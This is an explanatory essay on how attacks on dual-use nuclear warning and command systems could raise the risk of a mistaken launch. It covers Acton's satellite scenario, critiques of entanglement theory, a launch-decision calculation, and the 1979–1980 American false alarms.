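# How attacks on shared conventional, cyber and AI systems could lead to nuclear launch by mistake

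## Nuclear warning, command and the choice of when to launch

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs a way to detect an incoming attack, decide how to respond and send orders to the crews who operate the weapons. Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures that do this. The American system has more than 250 components, from early-warning satellites to simple phone lines, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). These components accumulated over decades without an overall design.

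Most of this equipment is dual-use, meaning that it serves both nuclear and conventional missions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite a US government audit which found that some of the systems were purely nuclear but most also supported conventional operations. An enemy in a conventional war may have good reasons to attack dual-use equipment, and the victim may be unable to tell whether the target is its conventional war effort or its nuclear forces. This may lead to inadvertent escalation, which is nuclear use, or steps towards it, resulting from conventional operations that were not meant to provoke it.

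Countries organise nuclear warning and command differently. The United States and Russia have large Cold War systems with a single decision-maker at the top, while China has a simpler and newer one. India and Pakistan put councils in charge and concentrate their command hubs near the political centre. Saltini and colleagues note that this concentration raises the worry that one attack could disable the whole command system. The American system is by far the best documented, so most of the detail below is about it.

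### From launch to decision

The first sign of a missile attack is heat from the missile's engines. Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, estimates that an American infrared satellite would detect the plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. The engines burn for four to seven minutes. After they cut out, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain have to take over tracking.

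An internal instruction from 2011 covers what operators do with these signals. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, released it under a freedom of information request, and Hayes (2026) describes its three stages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. In the discrimination stage, analysts work out whether the missile threatens the United States or its interests. Notification sends the result to the command centres. According to the instruction, tuning can change the rate of false reports but "can never" bring it to zero.

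Officers then hold an escalating series of conferences, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered. Many go no further than the officers, once someone has traced the signal to a harmless cause. Only the most serious reach the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. If the president gives the order, command posts on the ground or in the air pass it on as a coded message to the crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers.

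All of this has to happen within a missile's flight time. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine fairly close to the coast takes roughly 10 to 15 minutes.

Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary a good deal, mostly because they subtract different things:

| Source | Minutes left | What has to fit in them |
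|---|---|---|
| Andrew Brown, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | 18 to 28 | Everything except the launch process (2 minutes for land-based missiles, 12 for submarines) |
| War on the Rocks, a defence journal | 25 | Everything except a five-minute launch sequence |
| Bruce Blair, former missile launch officer, in The Japan Times (2017) | 10 at most | The president's decision alone |

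Blair's figure is probably the most useful one. The warning radars that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), so they would detect warheads roughly halfway through a 30-minute flight. A president who waits for radar to confirm the satellite report, and leaves five minutes for the launch, has about ten minutes to decide. This is a rough estimate, and newer radars may give somewhat more warning. The same calculation leaves almost no time to decide if the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

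In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) describes how much would have to happen in those ten minutes. He is a former head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. Aides must find the president, connect him to the system and verify his identity. They must then brief him on what the enemy seems to want, what the options are and how many people would likely die. The president must also ask whether the attack is real. In some scenarios, however, leaders would have days or weeks to decide, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

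### Why one sensor is not enough

American procedure requires two kinds of evidence before officers treat a warning as a real threat. The official term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is "dual phenomenology", which means two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Two infrared satellites would not be enough, because whatever fools one is likely to fool the other. Radar can expose some of these errors, since a glint of sunlight returns no radar echo. Past false alarms show why a second source matters. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four from the Cold War and later. Officers dismissed three of them when satellites showed no sign of a mass launch, but in the fourth, reflected sunlight had set off the satellite system itself.

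The rule has two weaknesses. It takes time, because the radars cannot confirm anything until the warheads come within range. It also assumes that both kinds of sensor still work, and Chambers and colleagues warn that a conventional war may already have damaged or destroyed some of them. A state in that position cannot check one kind of sensor against the other when it most needs to.

Analysts also weigh a warning against the international situation. In peacetime this is a strong safeguard against false alarms, because a surprise attack is so unlikely that a lone signal probably has an innocent cause. During a war, an attack is more plausible, so the same reasoning makes a false signal easier to believe.

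Regional war puts further strain on the shared satellites. Hayes shows that the same infrared satellites warn of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad and of nuclear attack on the United States, but under opposite rules. Troops have so little time to take cover that their commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one, and accept more false alarms as a result. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send a regional warning, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. Warnings of nuclear attack must still meet a much stricter standard, but they rely on some of the same hardware.

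### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without an order. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always-never dilemma and observe that many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. For example, a coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal officer whose president died before sending the code.

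No design can rule out both failures, so a state has to decide which it fears more. That depends largely on whether it has a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A disarming strike aims to take away that ability by destroying the state's nuclear forces, or its means of commanding them, before the state can use them.

Some nuclear weapons are much easier to destroy before launch than others. Chambers and colleagues judge American missile submarines on patrol to be highly survivable, and bombers can take off if warning comes early enough. Missiles in silos cannot move, and their locations are known. If leaders think they are about to lose such weapons, they feel pressure to strike, threaten or raise alert levels early. This pressure is called crisis instability.

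### Three answers to the fear of a disarming strike

Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. American documents often use the term "launch under attack" to mean much the same thing. China's version is called early warning counterstrike, and the Jamestown Foundation cites a December 2025 Pentagon report on its development. The policy protects silo missiles because an attacker can't be sure they will still be in the ground when its own missiles arrive. Harold Brown, later US secretary of defence, argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet attack on the silos look risky and unattractive. The policy can have this effect even if the United States never intends to launch on warning, as long as Moscow thinks it might.

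The risk is a launch against an attack that does not exist. Missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled, and for this reason a US government study from the missile-gap years already cast doubt on firing them on the basis of a warning system alone. In 1979 William Odom, a White House official, raised other objections. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack, and that the American missiles would in any case land on "empty Soviet silos". His superiors kept the option of launching on warning. Successive administrations have said that the United States does not rely on this option, while leaving opponents unsure whether it would be used.

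Chambers and colleagues consider a massive American launch against a nonexistent threat extremely unlikely, because officers caught every past false warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. They worry more about a bad decision made in the confusion of a real war. Their reading of the peacetime record is fair, but that record includes no case in which an enemy had just attacked the warning system.

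The alternative is to ride out an attack, which means waiting until it has landed before deciding whether to retaliate. This prevents a false alarm from triggering a launch, because the state does not fire unless weapons have exploded. However, the state risks losing its silo missiles, its leader, or the links between the leader and the surviving weapons. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President Kennedy, was willing to accept these risks. By one witness's account, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. Soviet planners also kept riding out as an option, and at first did not think their warning systems were good enough for a faster response.

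Winnefeld proposes a middle option in which the president would order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. The president could cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but it would stand if a real attack killed him. The scheme would fail only if a false alarm, a launch order and the loss of the president or the command system all happened together, which Winnefeld considers extremely unlikely. He is surely right about peacetime, but in a war where someone is already attacking command systems, those events would no longer be independent of one another.

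Pre-delegation gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as the destruction of the capital. It guards against an attack on the leadership, and Feaver and Geers point out that it costs next to nothing compared with hardening communications against every conceivable attack. In principle it could also give a president more time to decide, since one who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to hurry.

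Delegating launch authority only works if the commander holds everything needed to launch, including the means to make an order look genuine to everyone below him. Safety then depends on his judgement and on what he can find out while his communications are down. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even when neither side has crossed a recognised red line.

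### How nuclear and conventional war become entangled

Entanglement is any link between nuclear and non-nuclear forces that lets fighting over one endanger, or seem to endanger, the other. Acton, Li and Zhao describe four forms of it in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*.

- Dual-use weapons can carry either kind of warhead. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in a single version that takes both, so an enemy who bombs a DF-26 unit to protect its ships may destroy nuclear weapons without knowing it.
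- Dual-use sensors and communications do nuclear and conventional work at once. American early-warning satellites and radars look for nuclear attack and also cue defences against conventional missiles.
- Shared bases put both kinds of force within reach of the same raid. Russia keeps strategic bombers and missile submarines alongside ordinary aircraft and ships. Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017), in *Entanglement*, attribute this to cost and administrative convenience and not to any plan to shield the conventional forces.
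- Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly hit nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Russian leaders have long feared a disarming strike with precise conventional missiles. The Russian contributors to the same volume doubt that one would work, but a fear does not have to be well founded to affect what a government does in a crisis.

The second form matters most here because an attack on a shared sensor gives the victim a reason to fear a nuclear strike and takes away part of its ability to check whether one is coming.

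### The four-step chain

Put together, these pieces make an argument in four steps:

1. An attacker hits a system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.
2. The victim fears that a disarming strike is under way or about to begin.
3. The victim turns to launch on warning or to pre-delegation, so as not to lose the ability to retaliate.
4. The chance of a launch by mistake goes up.

The chain can run within an hour during a war, or over years if a government that merely expects attacks on its sensors changes its launch policy in peacetime. It can also stop at any step. A victim with well-hidden submarines may not fear a disarming strike, and one that does may still wait for confirmation. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* think that the loss of early-warning satellites could lead Moscow to begin preparing its missiles for launch, but that it would probably not launch them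 until radars had confirmed an attack or had themselves been destroyed. Each of the cases that follow can be checked against these four steps to see which steps happened and which people only feared.

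## An attack on American early-warning satellites: the scenario behind entanglement theory

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both preferred peace could still frighten each other into war. Sixty years later James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worked out what might happen if Russia or China attacked the satellites that warn the United States of a missile launch. Arguments about entanglement now often start from his scenario, which is easier to understand with some of the older theory.

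### Schelling's burglar and Posen's war

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) set out to test whether small chances of attack grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side comes to fear the other's fear. The full working is in Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but the householder may fire because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may fire because he can guess what the householder is thinking.

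Schelling turned this into a game in which each side either attacks or holds back. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, with h below 1, so both sides prefer peace. He then gave each side a fixed and publicly known probability of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality or by accident. If the other side's probability is P, a side can expect (1 − P)h from attacking and (1 − P) − Ph from holding back, so attacking is better only when P is greater than 1 − h.

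When h is 0.5, the limit is also 0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back and the risk from each stays at 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks to pre-empt it, and the side with the 80% chance, knowing this, attacks too. Schelling found that mutual fear between two calculating players either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain, rather than producing the spiral he had expected.

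The spiral returns when the governments depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other government sees this increased danger and may demand less evidence in turn. Both end up worse off than if they had kept their stricter standards. They can't easily agree to restore them, because neither can observe how much evidence the other will require in an emergency.

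Schelling's model contains the last two steps of the four-step chain, but nobody in it attacks the warning system. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, added a conventional war that might lead someone to do so. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, looked at NATO's northern flank, close to the home waters of many Soviet missile submarines, and warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could push leaders into decisions they did not want to make. He developed the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation*, a book first published in 1991 (Posen, 2014). He argued that large conventional attacks on a state's nuclear forces might provoke anything from a single demonstration shot to a full-scale attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. He also described a less deliberate route, in which a state tries to protect its weapons by raising alert levels or delegating launch authority,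 and so makes an accident more likely.

In *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, Blair (1993) found a similar pattern in the Cold War history of both superpowers. Their command systems were highly vulnerable to attack, and both came to rely on launch on warning and were prone to delegate launch authority.

### The satellites go dark

The word "entanglement" came later. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces it to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who pointed out in 2000 that Russian early-warning radars would lie close to any fighting in Central Europe, so even a minor conflict could endanger them. Steinbruner was concerned with harm to Russia's nuclear deterrent, whereas Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examined equipment far from the battlefield, much of it in orbit, paying particular attention to cases where the United States is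 the victim.

Suppose that NATO and Russia are fighting a conventional war in Europe. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at European targets. American infrared early-warning satellites detect the launches and cue missile defences, which shoot down enough of the missiles to weaken the attack. Russia then attacks the satellites so that more of its missiles will get through. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton (2018) calls this an "incidental attack" because the attacker wants to weaken the enemy's conventional operations and damages its nuclear operations in the process. China would have the same motive for such an attack in a war in Asia.

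The United States has few of these satellites. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, counted six in American plans at the time, with a handful of ground-based systems as backup. In 2014 General William Shelton, then head of the military's space command, acknowledged that losing just one satellite could leave the country unable to continuously monitor every place from which an enemy might launch.

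It is less clear how easily Russia or China could destroy the satellites, because they fly in very high orbits. *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* (Bahney and Péczeli, 2021) reported that China had a working ground-based missile against satellites in low orbits and probably intended to build weapons that reach much higher. The Washington Times (2025) cited a US congressional commission's finding that China has invested heavily in three types of ground-based anti-satellite missile. An attacker could also blind a satellite with a laser, or launch a cyberattack on the system that handles its data, without using a missile. Acton wrote that Russia was developing lasers for use against American warning satellites, and that some Chinese strategists openly advocated attacking such satellites in a conventional war.

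An attacker could also strike the radars. The Carnegie Endowment's 2017 volume on entanglement judged that Russia could carry out selective conventional strikes on American warning radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska, but that these might escalate the conflict. The British radar, at Fylingdales, is the most likely target. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, considered it the only large radar in the American warning network with much of a role in defending against the conventional missiles of the day. He expected more of the radars to take on that role as Russia and China built longer-range conventional missiles.

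Officers in Washington would first have to work out what had happened. A satellite can fail because of enemy action, a malfunction or space weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space*. When a Russian satellite hit a commercial Iridium satellite in 2009, US Space Command learned of the collision from the company. A hacker who is only collecting intelligence may also leave code that looks like preparation for sabotage, so the victim may wrongly believe that a destructive attack has begun.

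Even if officers knew that Russia had attacked the satellites, they would not know why. An attack meant to help conventional missiles get past regional defences would look much like an attack meant to prepare for nuclear war. Officers would also have lost the infrared half of the two-source check on any later alarm.

### Three ways to misread the attack

Acton describes three ways an attack on shared systems could lead to escalation. He applies one of them, crisis instability, mainly to China and Russia, and the other two to the United States.

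Crisis instability could begin with the United States bombing a Russian early-warning radar. The reason might be purely conventional, because those radars also track objects in space and could help Russia attack American satellites. But Moscow might take the loss of a radar as the start of the disarming strike it has long feared, with American missile defences ready to intercept any Russian missiles that survived. Russia might respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or threatening nuclear use, and Washington might take any of these as a sign that Russia was about to strike first. China might also disperse its missiles. Acton and colleagues note that this could look like preparation for nuclear use even if Beijing intended to keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

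Acton and colleagues thought that the United States, by contrast, was unlikely to worry about being disarmed by either country, although this could change if its communications with its nuclear forces became vulnerable. American submarines on patrol do not need early-warning satellites to survive. So if an attack on the satellites is dangerous, it must be for a reason other than fear of being disarmed.

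One possibility is misinterpreted warning, in which Washington wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. Russia may blind the warning satellites to get conventional missiles past the defences in Europe. But the United States also has missile defences meant to protect its own territory against a limited nuclear strike, and Washington may suspect that Russia wants to get a few nuclear missiles past those. Having a secure second strike does not remove this fear, because a president can be confident that the submarines will survive and still believe that Russia is about to launch a nuclear warhead at an American city or base.

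The other possibility concerns the damage-limitation window. If a nuclear war starts, the United States plans to limit the harm it suffers by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. This requires very good information, especially about mobile missiles, and much of it would come from dual-use systems. If China began disabling those systems during a conventional war, American leaders might fear that damage limitation would be impossible by the time the war turned nuclear. They would then feel pressure to act early, even if they saw no sign that China was about to use nuclear weapons.

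Acton thinks that an American attempt at damage limitation against Russia or China would almost certainly fail. He later added a preface to correct readers who thought he meant that the United States could successfully disarm either country. He argues that the United States plans for damage limitation anyway, and that political leaders in a large war might not understand how badly it would go. The damage-limitation window is the hardest of the three mechanisms to assess because it depends on how far a future president misjudges American capabilities.

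Acton thinks that after losing some satellites, Washington would be more likely to make nuclear threats, or to launch conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China, than to use nuclear weapons immediately. Either response could still escalate the war. Strikes deep inside Russia would be a major change in a war that both sides had kept limited, and they might set off crisis instability in Moscow. If the United States did use nuclear weapons, Acton thinks a limited strike to frighten the enemy into stopping is more likely than an attempt to disarm it.

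The American version of the scenario departs from the four-step chain at the second step, because Washington fears a limited nuclear attack, or the loss of an option, more than a disarming strike. The chain fits Russia and China better. The danger of the third step depends partly on launch policy. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton argued that American attacks on China's warning systems would become more dangerous if China adopted launch on warning, as it then seemed to be considering. He also argued that attacks on Russian or American warning systems would become less dangerous if those countries relied less on launching before impact.

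### The 2018 threat

In February 2018, a few months before Acton's paper appeared, the Trump administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy. In it, the administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". As far as Acton knew, no administration had explicitly made this threat before. Russia made a comparable threat in 2020. According to Bahney and Péczeli, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked critical government or military sites that it needed for a nuclear response.

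The American threat has some logic. During the Cold War, an enemy generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy American command and warning systems, so an attack on them would have been part of a nuclear war. Precise conventional weapons, anti-satellite weapons and hacking now make it possible to attack these systems without nuclear weapons. If the warning satellites only watched for nuclear attack, an enemy would have little reason to hit them unless it was preparing one, and Acton accepts that a nuclear response might then make sense.

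But because the satellites are dual-use, Russia and China also have an ordinary military reason to attack them. Acton objected that an attack on satellites would probably kill nobody, while a nuclear response might start a war that killed tens or even hundreds of millions of people. Moscow and Beijing might well decide that the American threat of nuclear retaliation was a bluff. If they attacked anyway, the president would have to choose between carrying out the threat and casting doubt on every other American nuclear threat.

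The threat could still deter some attacks, since an enemy unsure whether Washington would follow through might still be cautious. But it would also narrow the president's options if deterrence failed, while officers might still be arguing about whether the satellite had been hit or had broken down.

### Kroenig and Massa's objection

Kroenig and Massa think the danger is greatly overstated. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, they complain that scholars of entanglement talk about pressures and spirals but rarely explain why a leader would decide to launch. The explanation they find is the old idea of "use it or lose it", that a state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons will fire them first.

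They call this a false dilemma, because leaders nearly always have other choices. A state that fears a disarming strike can surrender or negotiate. It can hit back with conventional weapons, or in space or cyberspace. It can send submarines to sea, move its mobile missiles and put its bombers on alert. It can also make nuclear threats and hope the other side backs down.

Kroenig and Massa argue that starting a nuclear war is almost always the worst of these choices. A first strike might make sense if it could disarm the enemy, but no country can disarm the United States, which would still retaliate. A leader who fired to avoid a nuclear strike would therefore make one more likely. Firing only one or two weapons to scare Washington into stopping would not help much. A limited strike is frightening mainly because more may follow, and a state whose remaining weapons are vulnerable can't make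 that threat very convincing. The strike might instead persuade Washington to destroy those weapons.

The theory is also hard to reconcile with the rest of deterrence theory. Nearly all strategists believe it would be irrational to attack a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If they are right, Kroenig and Massa ask, why would a country do so merely because its own weapons were in danger?

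Kroenig and Massa also ask readers to imagine being the leader who has to decide. Nuclear-capable Russian bombers regularly fly near American airspace, and no serious analyst would advise a president to answer such a flight with a nuclear strike. Kroenig and Massa see no reason to expect worse judgement in Moscow or Beijing. They add that the possibility of an irrational leader does not support the theory, since such a leader might launch for any reason.

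Finally, there is rarely enough time. Kroenig and Massa imagine a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour that a radar picks up 100 kilometres away. The defender has six minutes in which to identify the aircraft, tell the leadership, decide on a nuclear attack, send the orders and launch. Many American aircraft are stealthy, so the real warning might be shorter still or might never come. Automatic launch or pre-delegation could in theory make a response possible, but Kroenig and Massa wrote in 2021 that no nuclear state had such a plan for this situation. (North Korea's 2022 law, which comes up later, may be an exception.)

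They even suspect that entanglement makes nuclear war less likely. Dual-use missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. An enemy who believes that attacking shared systems could lead to nuclear war also has a good reason to leave them alone. As evidence, Kroenig and Massa cite past wars that stayed conventional, which a later section examines.

### How well the objection holds up

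Kroenig and Massa argue persuasively that a deliberate first strike is unlikely. A leader who knows that no nuclear attack has started would have to be very desperate, or very badly advised, to begin a nuclear war with the United States because some radars had been destroyed. Their argument is less convincing about the danger of a launch by mistake.

Much of it concerns dual-use weapons, while Acton's scenario is about dual-use warning systems. Bahney and Péczeli, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, accept that the major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They think the main danger comes from threats to shared command and warning systems. A government might try a limited or reversible attack on these early in a crisis, because it could gain a military advantage without killing anyone, and the public might never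 find out. They add that, since the Cold War, states have removed many of the backups that made command systems more resilient. NSI's *Outer Space Earthly Escalation*, a study of Chinese views on space operations, advises American officials to prepare for space operations to escalate rapidly to the nuclear level, and gives the infrared warning satellites as an example.

The six-minute calculation does not apply to these systems, because losing a satellite does not force anyone to launch within six minutes. The danger may come hours or days later, when radar indicates incoming missiles and officers have no infrared data to check it against. The deadline is then the flight time of the supposed missiles.

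The appeal to deterrence theory has a similar gap. The prospect of retaliation gives a leader a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but much less reason to hold back if he believes the enemy has already started one. He then expects to suffer a nuclear attack whether he launches or not. He may still prefer to wait, especially if he has submarines at sea, but launching would be consistent with deterrence theory, because he would mistakenly believe he was retaliating.

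Kroenig and Massa's safer choices include dispersing missiles, alerting bombers and making nuclear threats. Acton thinks these responses are more likely than nuclear use, but he worries that the other side may misread them. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag his opponent with him. Nuclear threats frighten an opponent because they create a risk that neither side fully controls. A state can therefore reject a deliberate first strike, choose brinkmanship instead and still end up in a nuclear war.

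Kroenig and Massa come close to accepting this. They mention Posen's argument that a state protecting vulnerable forces might raise alert levels or delegate launch authority, and so increase the risk of an accident. They write that this "is plausible and may deserve further study", but treat it as an exception to the main body of entanglement theory. But it closely resembles the third and fourth steps of the chain. Their objection therefore rules out one route to nuclear war but does little to rule out the route that matters most here.

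### An illustration: how sure would a leader need to be?

A simple calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a warning arrives and a leader must either launch or ride out any attack. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If it is real, launching leaves the country better off than riding it out by an amount B, perhaps because the silo missiles get away before they are destroyed. If the warning is false, launching leaves the country worse off by an amount C, because it starts a needless nuclear war.

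The expected benefit of launching is pB, and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Launching on warning beats riding out when the benefit is larger than the cost, which happens when:

p > C/(B + C)

Schelling gives an equivalent rule in a footnote, which is to hold back as long as the odds, p/(1 − p), are less than C/B. The table below sets C at 100. All the numbers in this illustration are invented, and only the ratio between B and C matters.

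| Gain from launching if the attack is real (B) | How sure the leader must be before launching |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 67% |

B is small for a country with well-hidden submarines and reliable communications, because such a country loses little by waiting. An attack on the command system can make B much larger. If the leader thinks the next strike will cut the links to the submarines, or kill everyone who can give the order, waiting may make retaliation impossible. In the table, a rise in B from 5 to 50 lowers the required confidence from about 95% to 67%. A leader who follows the rule could then launch despite a one-in-three chance that there is no attack.

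The attack on the command system can also raise p. Suppose a radar alarm is 1,000 times as likely to occur during a real nuclear attack as on a quiet day, and that in peacetime the chance of a real attack at any given moment is 1 in 100,000. After the alarm, the probability of a real attack is still only about 1%. Now suppose the country is at war and the enemy has just destroyed its warning satellites, so the leader puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 250 before any alarm sounds. The same alarm then raises the probability to about 80%.

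Under the rule, a leader should wait if B is 5 and they are 80% sure, or if B is 50 and they are only 1% sure. The rule favours launching only when both B and the leader's certainty have gone up, and an attack on shared systems can raise both at once.

Kroenig and Massa could answer that this value of C is far too low. If launching on a false alarm would destroy the leader's own country, C might be 1,000 or more, and the leader would again need to be about 95% sure, even with B at 50. They could also object that the formula allows only two choices. Winnefeld's delayed launch order is a third, and it would keep most of B and avoid most of C as long as the leader could still cancel the order.

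Losing the satellites also gives a leader a reason to wait, because an alarm that officers cannot check against them deserves less trust. If the radar alarm is only 100 times as likely in a real attack as without one, the probability of a real attack in the wartime example falls from 80% to about 29%, well below every threshold in the table. The loss of the satellites ought therefore to make a careful leader more suspicious of both the enemy and the alarm. A president with about ten minutes to decide may become more suspicious of the enemy but forget to treat the alarm as less reliable.

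## The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

No enemy has ever attacked the satellites in Acton's scenario, so nobody knows how officers would handle an alarm after such an attack. The nearest evidence comes from peacetime false alarms, of which four are well known, two American, one Soviet and one Russian. The American ones are much better documented, because Congress investigated them and the government later declassified many of the papers.

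*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, in which officers at four command posts discussed a harmless signal or a change to the sensors. Officers held another 147 conferences about detected objects that might have threatened North America. They moved up only four times to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders and starts the first steps to protect bombers and command aircraft. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

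The first of the four false alarms came on 3 October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the White House official who had argued against launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

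### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The display had all the characteristics of an attack on American command centres, bombers and silos because it came from a scenario for testing the computers. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had not looked like this.

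In the 1979 alarm, software that simulated an attack somehow crossed from a test into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the fault and failed. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), could not tell the Air Force whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a test centre outside the mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

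Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that the radars were working normally and had detected none of them. The infrared satellites were also working and had detected no launches. The officers could check this because some of the sensors sent data straight to them as well as through NORAD. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting up to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

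By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and could ask the commanders, but he also had reason to play it down. Perhaps the crews reacted to the first warning before anyone formally changed their alert level.

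### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater reconstructed what followed. At about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. NORAD's staff had no display showing what their own computers were sending out. The screen at Strategic Air Command cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after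 a while the Pentagon began to receive reports of submarine-launched missiles.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. PBS describes displays that went from two missiles to none and then to 200.

Some alert measures continued anyway. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the standard procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

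The best-known story from these years probably dates from the night of 3 June 1980. In his memoirs Robert Gates, later defence secretary, described how Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association gives the June 1980 date. Kimball's date fits better because the hour matches and a chip that turns zeros into twos could easily produce a figure like 2,200.

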